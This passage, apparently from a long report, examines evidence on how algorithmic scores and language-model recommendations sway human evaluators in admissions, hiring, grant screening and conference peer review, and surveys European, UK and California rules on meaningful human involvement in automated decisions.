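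Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and about 4.0% of the others. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model also showed no sign of an effect.

The effect could still be large relative to an applicant's small chance of admission. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. At the upper end, an applicant's chance would rise from 4.0% to about 5.0%, an increase of more than a quarter, because of which model the draw picked. The best estimate is an increase of about a tenth. Lee and colleagues are right that the experiment rules out a large effect in percentage points, but it does not rule out one that applicants would care about.

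They also checked whether the effect grew as the two scores moved further apart, and found no steady pattern. (In this breakdown, the effects for applicants whom the first model rated higher have the wrong sign, judging by the admission rates printed beside them. With the signs corrected, seeing a score three points higher raised admissions by about 2.4 percentage points and seeing one five points higher lowered them by about 4.3, which is no steadier.)

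Every officer in the experiment saw a score, and the researchers varied only which one, so the result can't show whether having scores changed who got in. Scores might have made every officer focus more on the models' inputs, such as grades, and less on recommendation letters, which the models did not use. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at it, because the models were designed to predict officers' decisions.

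The result may mean that officers gave the score little weight. It may also mean that they took the score seriously but treated a 5 and a 6 as much the same, in which case a bigger difference could have influenced them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Recommendations that come with reasons

A third experiment falls between the other two, because experienced evaluators judged real proposals but saw explicit recommendations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with MIT Solve, which holds funding competitions for social ventures. The 228 participants, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 screeners from the wider community, screened 48 submissions to its 2024 health challenge. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and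 a written rationale.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's advice failed submissions 9 percentage points more often than those who did not. On criteria that needed judgement, screeners followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a factual criterion. Experts were affected as much as everyone else.

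A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as it recommended, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. When Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations, screeners did better with either kind of advice than with none, but the rationales brought no further improvement. The "oversight paradox" is that an explanation meant to help people check a recommendation may instead make them more willing to accept it.

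A revised version of the paper reports worse results for explanations. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the AI's recommendations improved decisions when shown alone but not when shown with explanations. Screeners who saw explanations rejected more submissions that the expert panel would have advanced, apparently because they read the AI's text instead of checking the submission. Correctness is still judged by the panel's opinion, so some of these rejections may be reasonable disagreements.

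The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 reported a factual failure were more likely to overrule it, especially when it gave a rationale. This may mean that closer reading exposes mistakes, but people who already doubt a recommendation probably also click more.

GPT-4's rationales were plausible and fitted its verdict, but they did not show how it had reached it. Other kinds of explanation may work better. A warning about a tool's bias, for example, gives the user a reason to doubt the tool, while a rationale mostly gives her a reason to agree with it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people given deliberately biased advice on parole made fairer decisions when they also saw explanations about fairness. Both the advice and the explanations were simulated, so it is uncertain how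 well this would work with a real system.

### Why the results differ

The résumé and admissions experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters.

| | Résumé screening | University admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Members of the public | Professional admissions officers |
| Files | Short résumés of equal quality | Full applications of very different quality |
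| Time | Four minutes for five people | A normal admissions season, under pressure |
| Stakes | Imaginary jobs | Real university places |
| Advice | Named the people to choose | A score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Biased advice against neutral advice or none | One score against another |

Of the possible influences on evaluators, the form of the advice has the best evidence. In the MIT Solve experiment, adding a rationale changed how often people followed the same recommendation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether those suggestions were right or wrong. Neither study compared a recommendation with a plain score, so the idea that "interview this man" has more influence than "7 out of 10" is plausible but an extrapolation.

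The evidence is mixed on whether professional expertise makes evaluators less likely to follow the scores they are shown. *AI Knows Best?* found that novices relied on the AI too much and experts too little. But the experts at MIT Solve were as easily influenced as the other screeners, and hiring experience made no detectable difference in the résumé experiment. Admissions officers also work in an institution that expects them to use their own judgement, which could influence them more than their expertise does.

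The information in the files is probably more important, though this is conjecture. An admissions officer who has read an applicant's essays and letters usually has reasons to admit or reject her that a score can't easily outweigh. The résumé experiment removed such reasons on purpose by making the four applicants equally good. To test this idea, researchers would have to give the same people both close and clear choices, with the same advice.

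The effects of time and stakes are also a guess, because neither experiment varied them. Time pressure may have mattered when people had four minutes to read five résumés, and Lane and colleagues attribute part of their result to the mental load of rapid screening. But the admissions officers were busy too. People may also take more care over a real university place than an imaginary job, although the MIT Solve screeners were judging real submissions and still followed GPT-4.

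The results may be compatible. The severe advice in the résumé experiment pointed entirely towards one group or the other, whereas an admissions officer typically saw a score one or two points away from the other model's. The two models also disagreed mostly about applicants in the middle of the range, whom the university seldom admitted anyway. Even officers who followed the scores closely might therefore have changed few decisions.

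At the start of its meeting, the funder's panel resembles the admissions officers, because its members are experts with full proposals in front of them. By the end, it has to choose among proposals of similar quality for the last few grants, which is much more like the résumé task. Scores are likely to have the most influence at that stage, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Following too much and too little

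Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different judgement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency of ordinary people to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a human.

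By this definition, the participants who copied the biased AI were not clearly showing automation bias, since no single set of résumés gave them a reason to choose differently. The MIT Solve screeners who rejected good submissions are a better example, because those submissions contained the evidence that persuaded the expert panel. The hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they overruled a test that predicted better than they did, though they may have had reasons other than distrust of the test.

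Which mistake people make depends partly on the task. MIT Sloan (2025) reports an analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for attention to the individual. Applicants often want individual attention, which may explain why some dislike algorithmic assessment even where it is accurate. But these findings concern preferences, and someone who says they would rather not use an AI may still follow it when shown its answer.

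Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, define the control problem as the tendency of a person working with a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much, or lack the confidence to challenge it. Engineers first noticed this in people supervising complex machines. People watch an unreliable tool closely because it keeps going wrong, but a tool that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert and little practice at catching its mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that, with some exceptions, institutions should not use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. They also favour dividing the work between people and machines so that nobody's job is simply to watch.

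Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives an economic explanation of how a better tool can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct hiring decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a thorough check always finds the right answer but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. If her tool is right 75% of the time, following it is worth only 0.75, so she checks and is always correct. If an improved tool is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and is correct 85% of the time. Her decisions get worse, although her choice is sensible given the effort that checking takes. In the full model, the tool's confidence varies between candidates, and she checks only those for whom it is low.

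Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each and pick the people with good mathematical skills. The applications came from an international survey that had tested those skills, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter worked with either no AI or a tool that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate |
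|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better tool took about as long as those with no tool, while those with the weaker tool took clearly longer, which is not quite what the paper's title suggests. The weaker tool seems to have made recruiters work harder, perhaps because they had to resolve more disagreements with it, but they did not click on significantly more sections of the applications.

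The difference in correct decisions between the two tools is small enough to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a larger advantage for the weaker tool on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, but even that result is borderline. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the result would replicate. He also notes that one group read that its tool had made "a few mistakes" and the other that its tool had made "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected them as much as the accuracy did.

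His main objection is that the 85% tool would have been more accurate alone than anyone who used it. The recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so an employer that cared only about correct decisions should have removed them instead of trying to keep them attentive. The objection is right for tasks that have a known answer and don't need a person to take responsibility. But for judgements like the panel's, the funder can't tell whether the tool has become good enough to use without human oversight.

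Organisations can pay overseers to stay alert, but this may become more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An overseer whose tool rarely fails can skip the checks for a long time before anyone finds out.

### What agreement rates leave out

To show that its staff are in control, an institution might report how often they overrule the software. Readers can learn very little from this figure alone. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two reviewers each overrule it 20 times. One overrules only the 20 wrong recommendations, so she makes no mistakes. The other overrules 20 correct recommendations and accepts all 20 wrong ones, so he is right only 60 times.

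For yes-or-no decisions with a known answer, the relationship is simple. If *a* is the share of recommendations a person accepts, *e* is the tool's error rate, and *w* is the share of all cases in which she accepts a wrong recommendation, then:

accuracy = (*a* − *w*) + (*e* − *w*) = *a* + *e* − 2*w*

The first bracket covers the correct recommendations she accepts, and the second covers the wrong ones she rejects. An institution that knows only *a* can't work out her accuracy.

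Dell'Acqua's results are also puzzling under this formula. He reports that recruiters followed the 85% tool about 74% of the time and the 75% tool about 53% of the time. To be right in 75% of cases while agreeing with the weaker tool in only 53%, recruiters would have had to accept its wrong recommendations in about 1.5% of all cases, and so catch roughly 94% of its errors. That is hard to believe when other recruiters, working without a tool, were right only 72% of the time. The figure for following the tool may measure something other than agreement, or it may contain a mistake.

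High agreement with an accurate tool doesn't show that people are deferring to it, because they might have reached the same decisions alone. Measuring the tool's influence requires a comparison with decisions people make without seeing its recommendation, as in the MIT Solve experiment.

People can also agree with a verdict and disagree with the reasons for it. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports on a screening tool that the programme later adopted. Staff audited 80 of its pass-or-fail decisions and agreed with 70. But they thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong for 53% of the submissions that both they and the tool had failed. An applicant given those reasons as feedback might have spent months fixing a fault that her project didn't have.

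Frequent overruling is also a poor sign of control. Lee and colleagues discuss two studies in which officials used their discretion with opposite effects. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and White children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, judges who departed from a recommended bail decision were harsher towards Black defendants than towards comparable White ones. A count of overrides would not reveal this difference. At "la Caixa", reviewers often overruled the models but rescued no eventual winners.

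Algorithmic sensitivity is more informative than an agreement rate where there is no agreed right answer, but a low value doesn't prove control either, since a panel that drew lots for every grant would have a sensitivity of zero. Zero is also not always the ideal value, because a score from an accurate tool is some evidence about a proposal, and a sensible reviewer might let it tip a close decision. Lee and colleagues say that their result does not endorse human oversight in general, and cite an argument by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, that oversight rules have helped to legitimise flawed systems.

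The tracking condition suggests a better test, in two parts. The funder could show reviewers the same proposal with different scores, and then proposals with the same score, one of which has a serious statistical flaw. Reviewers who are in control should respond strongly to the flaw and much less to the score. If they respond to neither, they are probably not reading the proposals. This would test only what happens after a proposal reaches a reviewer, so the panel could pass and still have no influence over the 380 proposals that the software removed.

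## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

European data protection law restricts some decisions made about people without meaningful human involvement. The imaginary funder therefore needs to know whether its panel's careful reading of 20 proposals counts as involvement in rejecting the other 380.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must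 still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article's rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to sign every result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into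 a contract. Otherwise the woman could have got an explanation from nobody, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked. (Herbert, the manager who rejected April on a system's recommendation, was in much the same position as the lender.)

According to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated score is an automated decision even when a person formally makes it.

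The Court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If EU law applied to the US admissions officers whose decisions hardly changed with the score they saw, they would probably not count as relying "strongly" on it. An officer who looked only at applicants with a 9 or a 10 probably would, because the score would decide which applicants were considered at all.

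### A machine-made shortlist

No person took part in rejecting the 380 applicants outside the funder's shortlist, so the problem in their cases is clear even without the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA matters more if the funder adds only a brief human check. Suppose a programme officer glances at the ranking and signs a list of 380 rejections. She formally makes the decision, but she draws strongly on the ranking, so the Court's reasoning suggests that the decision is still automated. If an outside supplier produced the ranking, the supplier may also owe applicants an explanation, as SCHUFA did. The 20 finalists differ because the panel reads their proposals in full and discusses them. This analysis applies a judgment about credit to grants, and a court might not accept all of it.

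The funder could try to use one of the exceptions. Under the regulators' guidelines, an automated shortlist may be necessary for a contract when, for example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and cannot realistically sift them without full automation. A funder with 400 proposals would struggle to make that argument, since people at "la Caixa" review about that many every year. Consent is also doubtful when an applicant's only alternative is to give up the chance of a grant.

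The funder's best defence may be that losing a grant does not affect an applicant significantly enough. The guidelines treat university admission and the denial of a job as significant. A five-year grant that pays the applicant's salary looks similar, but a small travel grant does not.

By contrast, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, accepted that a government agency may use software to select people for further checks even without a specific law. Staff must then meaningfully assess each person selected, and the agency must have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and keep reassessing it. A government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, adds that the selection may lead only to steps such as asking questions, with any consequences coming after a person has handled the case.

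"La Caixa" roughly followed this pattern in 2023, since people checked every proposal its system flagged. The imaginary funder does not, because the applicants who are harmed are those its software did not select for human attention.

### What the reviewer needs

The regulators' guidelines give little detail on what makes involvement meaningful in practice. The Dutch authority tried to provide that detail in a guide for organisations, which it finalised in July 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The consultation version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), breaks the idea into components but warns against using them as a checklist. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed similar questions in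 September 2025. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it has good examples of how oversight fails.

A reviewer must have the authority to change the result and be able to use that authority. Poland's employment service let its advisers correct an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. But their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers rarely made corrections. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that an organisation should not punish reviewers for mistakes, though it should still check the quality of their work. Ofqual's grading model in England had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the model.

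To be competent, a reviewer should know what makes a good application and understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results and when it tends to go wrong. Few people know both subjects well, so the Dutch guide suggests that a team can share the work. Courts may enforce this requirement, because an Austrian court has held that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

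The reviewer also needs access to all the relevant information, which may be more than the algorithm used. In one Dutch example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a manager can see that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, software flags a huge sum as possible fraud, but a person would recognize that it came from a misplaced comma. More information is not always better, because it may be private or reinforce the reviewer's prejudices, and too much of it can overwhelm her.

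Neither document sets a minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but both warn against targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because managers wanted volume.

A reviewer with authority, competence, information and time might still not think about the case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the hypothetical example of an interviewer who doubts that a candidate can lead, then sees that an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership a 9 based on a cover letter. Her impression is hard to put into words and the 9 looks precise, so she may defer to the score. Whether the reviewer actually considered the case is the hardest component for a regulator to check. A competent reviewer will often agree with a good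 tool, yet some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding.

The EDPS adds that the reviewer should want to protect the people affected, a condition the Dutch guide only touches on. It cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's and tended to put their company's interests first. It also recommends that organisations presume a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This presumption is close to the SCHUFA test, but it is good-practice advice, not a legal rule.

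### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 22's restriction does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act of 2024, however, regulates certain systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, and also requires human oversight.

The Act calls these systems "high-risk". In education, they include software used to decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, or monitor tests for cheating. The European Commission gives the example of an admissions system that reviews applications, transcripts and test scores. In employment, they include software used to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. The Act exempts some systems, such as those for narrow procedural tasks, but it does not exempt systems that profile people.

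In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect the classification because it cannot change what a system is for.

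Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the university or employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires someone to read every application, so a university could formally comply while leaving most of them unopened, although Article 22 of the GDPR might then apply.

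These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and employment. The EU's reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its makers significantly change its design, and they can keep selling the same model. Makers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include many universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

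### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not list the components of meaningful involvement.

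The larger change is that a British organisation may now automate significant decisions in most cases, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British version of the imaginary funder could probably keep its automated shortlist if it gave the 380 applicants these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. They could apply if the funder made its scoring fairer by having the software allow for career breaks caused by illness.

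California's privacy regulator has written the clearest definition of human involvement. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

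If the technology is covered, the business must give notice before using it and explain its use on request. It must often let people opt out, except in admissions and hiring if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations apply only to larger for-profit businesses, so California's definition does not cover public universities or most charitable funders.

| | Dutch guide to Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Act | California regulations |
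|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to overrule the result, without fear of punishment | Power to disregard or reverse the output | Not specified | Power to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Knowledge of the decision and general knowledge of the algorithm | Necessary competence and training | Not specified | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Everything relevant, including facts the algorithm lacks | Enough to understand the system and its output | Not specified | The output and any other relevant information |
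| Time | Enough for the kind of decision | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Actual consideration | A real assessment of the individual case | Awareness of automation bias, but no duty to examine each case | Involvement must be "meaningful" | Analysis of the output and other information |

A reviewer with 30 seconds per file can make little use of her authority or training, but only the Dutch guide deals directly with reviewers' time. California's duty to analyse other information may indirectly require that reviewers have some time.

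### Evaluations outside these rules

These laws largely do not cover journal review. It is not in any of the eight areas the AI Act treats as high-risk, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. California's list of significant decisions does not include publication either. Article 22 could apply, since a manuscript with a named author can contain personal data. But an author whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere, so a court would probably not find the effect significant enough. The same is probably true of academic conferences.

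From December 2027 the AI Act will regulate new software that ranks candidates for a professorship, but not software that rejects papers submitted to journals. This is a strange result, because universities hire and promote researchers partly on their publications. For journals, the demand for human involvement comes mainly from voluntary guidance such as COPE's.

It is unclear whether these rules cover grants. A fellowship that comes with a job may count as recruitment under the AI Act, but an ordinary project grant does not obviously fit any of the Act's eight high-risk areas. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, not organisations, so a funder that awards its grants to institutions may also argue that it made no decision about the researcher.

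### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives reasons to hesitate before extending the rules to journals and funders, as some people would. It surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful".

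Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They find it hard to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often overrule it when it is right. Of the usual remedies, training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can backfire, as they later did at MIT Solve. It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to check the algorithm's predictions.

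Green's second criticism is that the rules make bad tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and if it is not allowed to change any, there is no reason to show it to judges.

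Oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but the chief and the suppliers had decided that the police would use the system.

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions that researchers can later check, such as whether a defendant reoffends, and is less informative about choices between two sound proposals. His criticism of false reassurance still applies to the funder. A statement that "experts make every award" would be true, but it would distract attention from the software that made most of the rejections.

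### Justifying the tool first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in two stages before using it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to abandon either algorithms or human judgement.

In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses as wrong however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous and open tests. The agency can rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm if the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

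The agency must also show that its human oversight works. Green suggests quick experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

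Under this scheme, the funder could let software check page limits and eligibility, which need little discretion. Choosing the 20 most promising proposals needs a lot of discretion, and the funder has not tested its model, so people should make that choice for now. A charity or a journal has no elected council, but it could submit its report to the researchers it serves. This would burden a small journal, and Green intends the process only for government decisions above a certain level of importance.

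### Why individual review still matters

A tool that passes Green's tests will still make mistakes about particular people. Suppose the funder shows that its software screens out only 1% of strong proposals, fewer than its staff would. That is a good reason to use the software, but an applicant whose budget it misread because of a misplaced comma still needs someone who can look at her case and correct the mistake.

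Checking a sample of decisions doesn't solve this either. The EDPS notes that sampling usually takes place after decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. A system might also work badly for a small group that hardly appears in the sample. Individual complaints can reveal such a fault, as the Houston teachers' did, and even Huq accepts that they can help diagnose problems.

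Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many won't know that they can ask, and the answer may come too late. These are serious problems for applicant 21, who may not even know that software ranked her proposal. They are reasons to tell her promptly and to review her case before the funder spends the money. Green also objects that the reviewer will probably judge no better than the algorithm. This is less convincing when the applicant can point to a specific error, because the reviewer then has a fact to check.

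## Procedures that institutions use to keep judgement with people

Journals and academic conferences mostly fall outside these laws, so they have had to write their own rules. Computer science conferences have gone furthest, partly because they have so many papers to review. Conferences in that field publish full papers and can count as much as journals, and the largest now receive more than 20,000 submissions a year.

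### Banning language models

A conference that wants reviewers to make their own judgements can forbid them to use a language model. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 papers and 17,886 reviewers, tried a ban alongside a looser rule and tested what difference the ban made. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

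The ban prohibited reviewers from using a model at any stage of reviewing. The looser rule allowed them to use one to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. The organisers also applied the ban to a random tenth (1,686) of the papers whose authors accepted either rule.

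The results hardly differed between the papers ICML had moved to the ban and those it had not. It accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, rated them very slightly higher.

These results indicate what a conference can expect if it adopts such a rule, but they are much weaker evidence of how language models affect reviews, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one use that it disallowed. The true figures could well be higher, since reviewers may not admit to breaking the rules and the survey excluded those the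 organisers had already caught.

The ban changed some behaviour. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through a commercial classifier of AI text, which labelled 48% as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35% among those assigned to the looser rule. Because that gap is only 13 percentage points, the experiment would show any effect of machine-written text at about an eighth of its real size. When reviewers under the two rules scored the same paper, their scores differed by 0.002 on average, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Multiplying that margin by eight gives more than half a point. On this rough calculation, which assumes the classifier is accurate, machine-written reviews could be half a point harsher or kinder than human ones without the experiment detecting it.

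To enforce the ban, the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because an author who was also serving as a reviewer had broken it. Any co-authors lost their submission too, even if they had followed the rules. In their statement *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They also deleted the offending reviews, which left some area chairs looking for replacements at short notice.

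The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the exercise absurd because reviewing on this scale was already meaningless and the proposed remedies only make it more burdensome. The survey supports part of this complaint, although "meaningless" is too strong. Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, and others had been unsure which uses were allowed.

The looser rule forbade asking a model for a paper's weaknesses but did not mention checking technical correctness, which 41% of reviewers under that rule used a model to do. The distinction is awkward because an error is a weakness. Finding errors is also the task at which models beat people most clearly. A rule that let models look for errors but not judge importance would fit the evidence better, though it would be no easier to enforce. One reviewer admitted not feeling complete ownership of a review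 written with a model's help, which is the problem Zeiser describes in hiring.

Measuring the effect of the tools themselves requires an experiment that varies them. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed one for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance.

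### Labelled machine reviews

AAAI-26, a general conference on AI, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in its main track one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, using credits donated by OpenAI.

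The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so a tired committee member would have had to work out the AI's verdict before adopting it. The AI reviews also did not replace any human reviewers, whereas King and Worthington's proposal would replace many.

Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the most for spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was bad at judging novelty and significance. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-generated, so both enthusiasts and opponents may have been overrepresented.

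Committee members' responses provide a reasonable argument for using both AI and human review. Among them, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The true share may be higher, because people are bad at noticing such influence, as Jakesch's experiment with a biased writing assistant showed. The low figure could also mean that most members ignored the AI review, in which case it did little to protect the decision against missed errors. Because every paper got an AI review, nobody can tell whether the reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted. The conference could have created a comparison group by withholding AI reviews from a random tenth of papers.

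Committee members could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase, but only authors whose papers advanced could reply. The system sometimes misread equations and tables, and an author whose paper was rejected in the first phase because of such a mistake had no opportunity to point it out.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one deliberate flaw. It found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a model given a single instruction, with another model judging whether each review had found the flaw. The system worked in stages. The stage that assessed significance found 53% of the significance flaws, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. The system therefore left out some flaws it had already found, and a committee member who read only the final review could not have known this.

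### Saying who does what

A label showing where a comment came from doesn't tell people what to do about it. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, tried to settle this in advance for 2027. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) promise that no AI system will decide whether to accept or reject a paper. They add that "human in the loop" is not a sufficient answer. People also need to know what the system produces, who sees it, what they should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it.

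The organisers planned four tools, which CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes in detail.

| Tool | What it may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Report missing information | Authors get a short time to correct it |
| Matching | Suggest three reviewers for each paper | An associate chair accepts them or finds others |
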